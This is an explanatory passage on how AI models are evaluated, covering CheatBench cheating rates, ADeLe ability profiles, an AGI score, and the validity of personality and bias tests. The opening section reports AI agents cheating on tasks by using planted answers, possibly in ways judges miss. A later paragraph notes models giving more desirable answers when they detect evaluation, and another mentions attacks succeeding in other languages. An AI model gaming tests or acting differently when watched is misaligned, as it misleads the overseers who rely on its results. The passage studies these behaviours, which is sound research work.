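Small changes to the prompt can alter the results. Adding an instruction like "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it. Gemini 3.8 Flash even had a higher score after an instruction to submit its own work. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed one sentence so that the agent's task was to demonstrate its ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess algorithms. The earlier wording may have left agents unsure whether they could use a chess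 program.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter even more, so a CheatBench score describes the model and harness together. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with Meta's own harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. That average leaves out sycophancy, which doesn't use a harness. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, at 51.7% and 49.2%, but its rate rose in some categories and fell in others.

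Other tests have found much lower rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, the rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's hacking exercises. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict CheatBench, but they do show that no single rate of cheating applies to AI agents in general.

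A low cheating rate can also reflect a lack of skill. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer agents, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They also used a smaller share of the clues they found, so skill at searching doesn't explain the whole difference. AISI, by contrast, found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating across the models it tested, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

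Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned. The agent might have left the planted answers alone and still cheated in a way the judge wasn't set up to detect.

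## What does a profile of abilities add to a single score?

Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of work. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly may be failing on specialised facts, on long deductions, or on some questions of every kind. Breaking accuracy down by subject helps only a little, because a model that scores 60% in law and 80% in history may just have been given harder law questions.

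In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) to profile models' abilities. A demand level rates how much of a given ability a question requires. An ability profile lists the level of demand a model can cope with for each ability, so questions and models share the same scales. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, and the supplement to that version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) adds many tests of the method.

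### How ADeLe turns answers into abilities

The method starts with 18 rubrics. Each is a scale that describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and gives three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life.

The remaining two cover atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that similar items have appeared in books or online, and volume reflects how long the item takes a competent person. Ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, have a high volume but require little mathematical ability. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

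Level 0 means the item doesn't need the ability. Above that, each level should be about ten times harder to reach, so that nearly everyone can solve a level 1 item, but only one person in 100 can solve a level 3 item and one in 10,000 a level 5 item. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgement, guided by education statistics, without counting how many people could solve each item.

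The study used 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, rated every item on every rubric with a whole number from 0 to 5, producing 289,944 ratings. Fifteen models then answered the items: six from OpenAI, five versions of Meta's Llama 3, and four smaller Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

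To measure one ability, the researchers sort items by their demand for it and plot the model's success rate at each level. Hardly any items require only one ability, so they keep an item at level 4, for example, only if none of its other demands is above 4. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve reaches 50%. (They actually calculate the area under the curve, which is usually almost the same number and can't be negative.)

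Llama 3.1 405B has a measured ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on the 3,785 items that passed the filter. We should therefore expect it to solve about half of the items at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test has 100 items at each demand level from 1 to 5 that mainly require knowledge, and another 100 at each level that mainly require long reasoning. Model K has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and model R has the reverse. If we use an item's demand level as its difficulty and set discrimination to 1, the two-parameter logistic model gives these chances of success.

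| Demand level | Success on the model's stronger kind of item | Success on its weaker kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 12% |
| Average | 81% | 50% |

Models K and R both score 65% overall, so their averages give a buyer no reason to prefer either. Suppose the buyer wants a model to plan shifts for a small shop, with a dozen rules about who can work when. This task has a knowledge demand of 2 and a reasoning demand of 4. K has a 95% chance of meeting the knowledge demand and a 27% chance of meeting the reasoning demand. R has a 73% chance of meeting each, so R is the better choice. For a legal question with a knowledge demand of 4 and a reasoning demand of 2, K would be better by the same margin.

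It is less clear how to combine the two figures into one prediction. One simple formula that Zhou and colleagues tested takes the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product. (The full formula covers all 18 scales and adds a term for guessing.) This gives K a 51% chance and R 73%. If the task needs both abilities and they fail independently, we should multiply the figures instead, which gives 26% and 53%. Model R is ahead either way, but a profile is a better guide to which model will do well than to exactly how often it will succeed.

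### Why the other models make no difference

The average also depends on the mix of items. If the testers added 300 more knowledge items at level 5, K's average would fall to 62% and R's to 53%, but their success rates at each level and their profiles would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues give a similar example with Llama 3.1 405B. Repeating its 699 hardest science items 500 times would cut its accuracy from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

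Estimates from item response theory usually depend on which other models took the test, and so do the results of factor analysis. Zhou and colleagues point to two studies of language models, published only months apart. One found three factors, and the other found a single general factor. In ADeLe, by contrast, difficulty comes from the rubrics and a model's abilities come from its own answers, so each model's profile would be the same if the researchers had not tested the other 14.

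The profile still depends on which items are in the battery. An item with a demand of 4 for both knowledge and reasoning counts towards both abilities, so a model that fails it only for lack of knowledge also gets a lower estimate for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how demands correlate across the battery's items and may be less accurate when few items test mainly one ability.

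Estimates for the strongest models also depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve, because the battery has few very hard items. If a model solves 80% of items at level 5, its ability would be 6.4 on the curve used for models K and R, but 7.8 on a curve half as steep. To set the steepness, the researchers assume that success falls to zero by a hypothetical level 20, and they give this point half of the total weight in the fit. Models released since o1 are much stronger, so many of their abilities would probably lie above the level of the hardest items. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the top level into levels from 5 to 10 and above.

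### What benchmarks require besides their stated target

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended. A good test of logical reasoning should include items at many levels of logical demand, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity, and require little else, which they call specificity. Many of the 20 benchmarks fell short on at least one of these.

| Benchmark | What its designers set out to measure | What the ratings showed |
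|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Substantial demands on nearly every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Logical and spatial reasoning | Substantial demands on several other abilities |
| TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason | Reasoning about time | Too narrow a range of difficulty |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | A wide range of levels on many scales |

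A low score on the Civil Service Examination could therefore come from weak logic, missing knowledge or poor reading. Differences in what tests demand may explain some of the disagreement about whether language models can reason. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the study its researchers worked on, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

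Features that have little to do with the intended ability also matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which items a model would get right from only three numbers: how unusual the item is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. The predictions were fairly good, scoring 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that designers should control these features if they want a benchmark to measure what its name suggests.

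### How well demands predict success

The 0.74 is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Average accuracy scores 0.5 because it gives every item the same prediction. A useful method must score higher, ideally on items unlike those it learned from.

For their main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each model's successes from the 19 numbers for each item. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the item's words, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text. The supplement adds a simpler comparison, in which GPT-4o gave each item one overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5. The table gives averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

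| Basis of the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand numbers | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama trained on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the trained Llama at separating successes from failures, but their predicted probabilities were more accurate, with an average error of 1.1 percentage points compared with 4.3. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training took four seconds, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The demand ratings' advantage grew when the researchers held out whole benchmarks from training. The word summary then did slightly worse than chance, probably because it had learned which topics were easy in the training benchmarks.

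On unfamiliar benchmarks, a single difficulty rating predicted results almost as well as the full set of demands, coming within 0.05 of it. Much of an item's predictability therefore comes from its general difficulty, although the separate demands add something. They also give some indication of why a model failed, which a single rating can't.

The predictions were less reliable for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, a harder battery should improve the predictions. Even so, the published figures may not apply to newer models.

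Microsoft reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This looks like a misreading of the AUROC, which isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. The AUROC for those two models was 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

These results also come from the random forest, which learns directly from a model's successes and failures without using its ability profile. When Zhou and colleagues used a formula to compare abilities with demands, as in the example of the shop, the best version reached 0.76 on the whole battery. Its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The profile is easier to understand than the random forest, but a company deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task would do better to use the forest.

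### Ten abilities in one percentage

Some researchers measure a profile of abilities and then add up the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential account of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

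| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points, but none of the gain came from long-term memory or speed. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so much of any further gain has to come from abilities that hadn't improved at all. A reader who saw only the totals wouldn't know this, and might expect another 30 points of similar progress to bring GPT-5 close to AGI.

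The sum also counts a point in one ability the same as a point in any other. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing new memories. It gets nine points towards AGI for its speed, although he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. That seems too harsh for a model with so many strengths, but it shows how much the result depends on how the scores are combined.

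A system can total 100% only with full marks in every ability, but different profiles can produce the same lower total. The total is therefore better for showing whether a system has met the definition than for describing one that is partway there. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. But it points out that the definition doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, which is different from covering many abilities.

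Even before they are added up, the ten scores lack the common scale of difficulty that an ADeLe profile has. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning and four for vision come from different tests, so they don't show that its reasoning is better than its vision, or which visual tasks it can do. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to charts that present accuracy in different subjects as a set of capabilities.

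### Can a language model rate the demands?

An ADeLe profile depends on accurate demand ratings, all of which GPT-4o produced. To check them, five of the study's authors rated 50 items on each of the 18 scales, with three people rating each item. They discussed large disagreements and settled small ones by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement among the human raters before discussion was slightly lower, at 0.83.

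This shows that GPT-4o understood the rubrics much as their creators did. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because outsiders might read the rubrics differently and, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, there are no correct ratings to compare them with. The choice of rater made little difference. The AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.835 with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, another large model, and 0.803 with ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

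GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so its weaknesses might have affected its ratings. For instance, it might have rated an item too low because it missed the difficulty that made it fail. The researchers checked whether its disagreements with the human ratings correlated with its failures and found almost no correlation on average (−0.06). On individual scales the correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but with about 50 items per scale, such values could easily arise by chance.

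### Are there really 18 separate abilities?

Zhou and colleagues found that most pairs of the 18 scales had low or moderate correlations, and some had negative ones. If a rater gave every hard item high marks on all the scales, the 18 would in effect be a single scale. Only two correlations were above 0.8, and both involved the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which is broad and hard to separate from logic and critical thinking.

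The random forest predicted almost as well with fewer scales, though. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it scored 0.742 with six of the 19 numbers and 0.747 with all of them. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful scales vary between model families, so a selection that suits today's models may not suit later ones. For example, Volume was among the ten most useful numbers for OpenAI's models and Llama but not for the DeepSeek group.

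Separate demands also don't prove that models have separate abilities. Items could differ in how much logic and how much knowledge they require even if every model good at one were equally good at the other. The better evidence is that the models' profiles have different shapes. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while the models trained to reason at length did much better on logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, even at 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence for separating knowledge from reasoning. There is less evidence for finer distinctions, such as the three scales for different kinds of metacognition.

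The categories may also suit people better than machines. Hou and colleagues found that grouping tasks by human cognitive categories barely helped predict models' scores. Zhou and colleagues drew ADeLe's categories partly from research on animals and AI, and left out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative about machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities a fifth of their total score.

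ADeLe can work as long as models fail more often when demands are higher, even if its categories don't match separate mechanisms inside a model. To check this for each demand, Zhou and colleagues used only the items on which no other demand was higher. Success fell as demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales, and the correlation was stronger than 0.25 on 14 of them. ADeLe also predicted success better than two other ways of classifying items. On familiar tasks it scored 0.84, while Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals, and a set of six common uses of language models each scored 0.66. Some of that advantage may come from ADeLe using more numbers.

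The exception was spatial reasoning, where items rated as more demanding were no harder for the models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable items. Because the fitting method forces every curve to fall eventually, each model still received a number for its spatial ability, but that number means little until someone tests the models with better items. The estimates for understanding other minds are also uncertain because they rest on only about 300 items.

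Even when a scale works well, the profile records whether a model succeeds, not how. A high level for logical reasoning means that the model solves items that GPT-4o rated as logically demanding. The atypicality ratings can help researchers spot success that comes from memory, but a model that uses a shortcut on unusual items would get the same profile as one that reasons through them. The 18 scales also leave out propensities, although *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's authors, discusses adding them.

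## How can we tell whether a test measures the trait it names?

A test gives a model a score even if the trait it names had no effect on the answers. ADeLe's scores for spatial ability may be an example. To find out what a score means, psychologists check whether it stays the same when they repeat the test, whether it agrees with scores on other tests of the same trait, and whether it differs from scores on tests of other traits. They also check whether it predicts behaviour outside the test, and whether the items work the same way for everyone who takes the test. The results are the evidence for the test's construct validity.

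Personality questionnaires are an example of how these checks work for language models. The respondent rates statements such as "I worry about things", usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Many studies use questionnaires on the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). If a model's answers described it accurately, a developer could use a quick test to learn a lot about how it tends to behave.

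Some research supports using questionnaires in this way. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) count Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who have shown that models can give stable profiles and that prompts can steer models towards different personalities. But the 2026 paper's own results and several other recent studies suggest that the profiles mostly reflect something other than personality.

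### Do the answers repeat?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They tested the Big Five traits and self-regulation, collecting 27 answers to each question by varying the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's output. After the training, answers varied less on five of the six traits. The correlations between traits also became more like those in people. For example, higher self-regulation went with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism.

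*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also found that repeated tests gave stable profiles that differed between models. Models were harder to recognise by their profiles across languages than within one language, so the profiles depended partly on how the researchers asked the questions.

Stable answers can still have nothing to do with the trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, and five of them chose the same number for every statement. Those answers are perfectly consistent, but they don't measure neuroticism, because they show equal agreement with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool."

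Agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against neuroticism, so testers reverse its score. Meyer and colleagues use reversed statements to separate a trait from response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement says. Their statistical model is

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the response bias. The sign k is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. The trait therefore moves the answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. A researcher can estimate both from the averages:

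θ = m + (ordinary average − reversed average) / 2

b = (ordinary average + reversed average) / 2 − m

The table applies these formulas to two imaginary respondents on a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3.

| Respondent | Average on ordinary statements | Average on reversed statements | Neuroticism | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

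A questionnaire with only ordinary statements would give both of them a neuroticism score of 4.

Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who took the same questionnaire. People who scored high on the ordinary neuroticism statements tended to score low on the reversed ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. Response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the combined variation from trait and bias, where ρ is this correlation. That share is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the Big Five, it ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

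These percentages describe differences between models, so they wouldn't reveal a trait that all the models shared to the same degree. However, most trait estimates were near the middle of the scale, so there was little sign of a strong shared trait either. Misread negations don't explain the result, because the correlations barely changed when the researchers left out reversed statements that contained a negation.

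Larger open-weight models had only slightly less response bias, and the trend was not statistically significant. The ten commercial models had less bias on average, but even leading ones such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 got noticeably different profiles from the ordinary and the reversed statements. A researcher could change a model's apparent personality by choosing which statements to include.

Response bias also inflates internal consistency, a common measure of reliability that shows how well a test's items agree with one another. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For n items with an average correlation of r, the standardised version is

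α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61. With ten items, that gives an alpha of 0.94, which most researchers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On scales where about half the items were reversed, the average correlation fell to about zero. Across 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and internal consistency was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

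Some of the 29 were choice tasks, and these did no better. A model that prefers one option's label can appear to like risk, much as it could have appeared cautious in the bets that Hou and colleagues relabelled. For questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, a simple remedy that nobody had tested. Reversing the scale on all of them doesn't help.

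### Same trait or same format?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether scores depend on the trait or on the method of testing. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. Two tests of the same trait should agree, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than tests of different traits do, which is called discriminant validity.

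The table gives invented correlations for a group of models. Each model takes a questionnaire and a choice task for risk-taking, and a separate questionnaire and choice task for agreeableness. The diagonal shows how strongly each test's scores correlate when the test is repeated.

| | Risk questionnaire | Agreeableness questionnaire | Risk task | Agreeableness task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk questionnaire | 0.9 | | | |
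| Agreeableness questionnaire | 0.6 | 0.9 | | |
| Risk task | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Agreeableness task | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

All four tests are repeatable, but they fail both of Campbell and Fiske's checks. The risk questionnaire correlates at only 0.2 with the risk task, which is named for the same trait, and at 0.6 with the agreeableness questionnaire, which has the same format. Squaring these correlations shows that the first pair shares 4% of its variation and the second pair 36%. Random error can't explain the 0.2 correlation. With repeatabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, two tests of exactly the same trait should still correlate at √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85.

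The scores therefore depend more on the format than on the trait. The table doesn't show whether the questionnaire, the task, or both fail to measure risk-taking. Agreeable models may take more risks, which would explain the 0.6 but not why two tests of risk-taking agree so little. Until someone explains that, neither test is a good basis for calling a model a risk-taker.

Response bias alone could produce the 0.6. Two questionnaires that measure unrelated traits will still correlate if they contain only ordinary statements and a model has the same response bias on both. If we ignore random error, the correlation equals the share of the variation that comes from bias, so a share of 60% gives 0.6. The shares that Meyer and colleagues found would give 0.81 to 0.90, although in practice the bias carries over less well from one kind of test to another. Reversing half the statements on each questionnaire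 would cancel out the bias and bring the correlation to about zero.

Plisiecki and colleagues found a large overlap between real questionnaires. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, emotion and well-being, presenting one statement at a time. They calculated a single score for each questionnaire, weighting the statements by how the models' answers varied together. In a principal component analysis of the 45 scores, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second explained 12.0%.

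Ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary here, scores from an empathy questionnaire correlated with the main component at 0.95, and scores from a mindfulness questionnaire at 0.94. The two sets of scores must therefore correlate with each other at 0.77 or more, so a researcher who knows a model's score on one questionnaire learns little from the other.

To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. On some statements, the models disagreed much less with one another under this instruction. A score based on those statements correlated with the component at 0.86. One explanation is that the models differ in how readily they claim human experiences as their own, but differ less when describing someone else.

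Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated 300 of the statements on six properties. Models high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. Social desirability had the stronger association (−0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life, in standardised units). Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements followed the component.

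Self-attributed experience is therefore only part of the explanation. A general tendency to agree might account for some of the rest, because the weights came from the models' own answers and not from the questionnaires' scoring keys. A high position on the component reflects only which statements a model endorses, so it doesn't show that the model has experiences. Models from the same company can also score far apart. The 50 models ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, with GPT-5.4 at 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.3.

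### Can a biased model pass a bias test?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each one's designers said it measured. They then dropped eight with saturated scores or formatting problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

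Benchmarks for reasoning correlated with one another, but they correlated about as well with benchmarks for knowledge. Benchmarks for bias often correlated only weakly or even negatively with one another, although they supposedly measured the same thing. They may still be good tests, because bias may be several different things and each benchmark may measure one of them well.

A test's format mattered at least as much as its subject. Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple-choice tests, written answers that a program matches to a key, and written answers that a language model judges. Sharing a format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (0.275 versus 0.138). In tests of bias, the gender and race versions of one benchmark agreed with each other more than two different gender benchmarks did. The invented table shows the same pattern.

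Two kinds of refusal test may measure a single trait. One measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the other how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did better on the first tended to do worse on the second. Desai and colleagues treat the two as distinct concepts, but a single propensity to refuse could produce the same pattern, because a model that refuses too little does badly on the first test and one that refuses too much does badly on the second.

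One of their examples is BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered from the text. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly.

Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the study, describes the opposite error in a report by the Italian site TecnoAndroid. A biased model that can spot the trap will choose the neutral answer and pass. The same model might still favour men when comparing job applications, where nothing signals a test for bias.

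The results for the 53 models fit this criticism. Accuracy on BBQ ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Its average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias ones (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The structure of the items is more convincing evidence than these correlations. The other bias benchmarks disagree among themselves, so they make a poor standard, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

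The problem matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. They report BBQ's separate bias score less often.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, has a different flaw. It has a model predict whether someone earns over $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education, and penalises differences between groups. A model that has learned more about real income inequalities may predict larger differences and get a worse score. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks did tend to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this correlation was stronger than the one between its rankings and those of other bias benchmarks.

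### Does the score predict behaviour?

A questionnaire might fail some of these checks and still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Han and colleagues tested this with 12 assistant models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They adapted psychological tasks in which human behaviour is related to personality. In one task, a card game, the player decides how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties. To measure sycophancy, they gave a model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether the model changed its answer.

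Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did best, with 82% of its associations in the direction expected from human studies, and was the only model clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also used prompts to give the models an agreeable personality. Agreeable people are more inclined to go along with others, so the prompts would be expected to make the models more sycophantic. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed only weakly and inconsistently. A developer who checked the prompt with only a questionnaire would conclude that it had worked.

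The comparison with people isn't exact, though. Studies of people test whether more agreeable people behave differently from less agreeable ones. Han and colleagues instead compared repeated runs of each model to see whether its behaviour changed along with its self-reports. If a model's self-reports hardly vary between runs, they can't predict much about changes in its behaviour, even if they are accurate on average. The experiment with prompts is stronger evidence because the self-reports changed a lot. The tasks may also be poor measures of the models' behaviour, in which case even an accurate questionnaire would fail to predict the results. None of the models were built to reason at length, so newer models may behave differently.

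Designing a questionnaire for language models doesn't seem to be enough to make their self-reports match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between the two with such a questionnaire. It also describes earlier research in which models gave more socially desirable answers as they saw more questionnaire items, with shifts of up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models, and the researchers attributed it to the models detecting that they were being evaluated.

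### Do the items work alike in people and models?

Comparing a model's score with people's also requires checking that the test items work the same way for both. An item does if a person and a model with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give a particular answer. When this holds for a whole test, psychologists call it measurement invariance.

Suppose a memory item asks for a string of digits in order. Its difficulty is 1 for people, who have to remember the digits, but −1 for models, which still have them in the prompt. Under the two-parameter logistic model, if the item's discrimination is 1, a person with an ability of 0 will succeed 27% of the time and a model with the same ability will succeed 73% of the time, solely because the item is easier for the model.

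If only a few items are easier for models for reasons other than memory, a researcher can find them by comparing them with the rest of the test. But if every item is easier by the same amount, the answers look exactly as they would if the models had better memories. The researcher then needs evidence from outside the test, such as how the models score when the digits are no longer visible.

*Position* gives two reasons why results from human tests may not carry over to models. Researchers calibrate the test items only on people, and the trait may depend on having a body and a social life. For example, agreeing with "I like to go to parties" is reasonable evidence of extraversion in a person, but it may not be in a model, which has never been to a party.

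*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared 18 models with people on multiple-choice exam questions in reading, US history and economics. The models' answers matched people's best in reading, but the correlations weren't very strong overall. A question that is hard for students may therefore be easy for a model, or the reverse, so a model and a student with the same score may not know the material equally well. The paper advises against using language models in place of students to try out new exam questions.

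For personality questionnaires, researchers usually look at how the items group together. People's answers to one extraversion statement tend to agree more with their answers to other extraversion statements than with their answers to statements about worry. If the questionnaire measures the same traits in models, the models' answers should form the same groups.

Personality questionnaires mostly don't measure the traits they name when given to language models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires didn't validly measure similar constructs in models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models' answers didn't reproduce the five personality factors found in people, and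 that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025), none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that a questionnaire is meant to distinguish.

Other ways of testing have given better results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that inferred models' values from their free-form writing. The values were arranged much as a leading theory of human values predicts. In another study, which added detailed scenarios and choices to the usual statements, agreeable models scored low on the darker personality traits, as we would expect. Perhaps models have consistent tendencies that rating scales miss. But, as with other human-like results, the models may just have learned which traits people associate with one another.

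The same check applies to translations. TecnoAndroid describes a second study from the Stanford group, on safety tests translated from English. An attack that fails in English may succeed in another language because the model's defences are weaker in that language, or because the translation changed the request or made it harder to understand. A single score can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers propose estimating the difficulty of each request separately from the model's general robustness and the gap between languages.

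### How often do benchmark designers make these checks?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for 445 language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024, narrowed them down using keywords and a language model, and divided the remaining papers among 29 experts. The table shows how many benchmark papers followed some basic practices.

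| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

A definition is less useful if other researchers reject it. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. This was a particular problem for tests of alignment, which often measure things like harmlessness.

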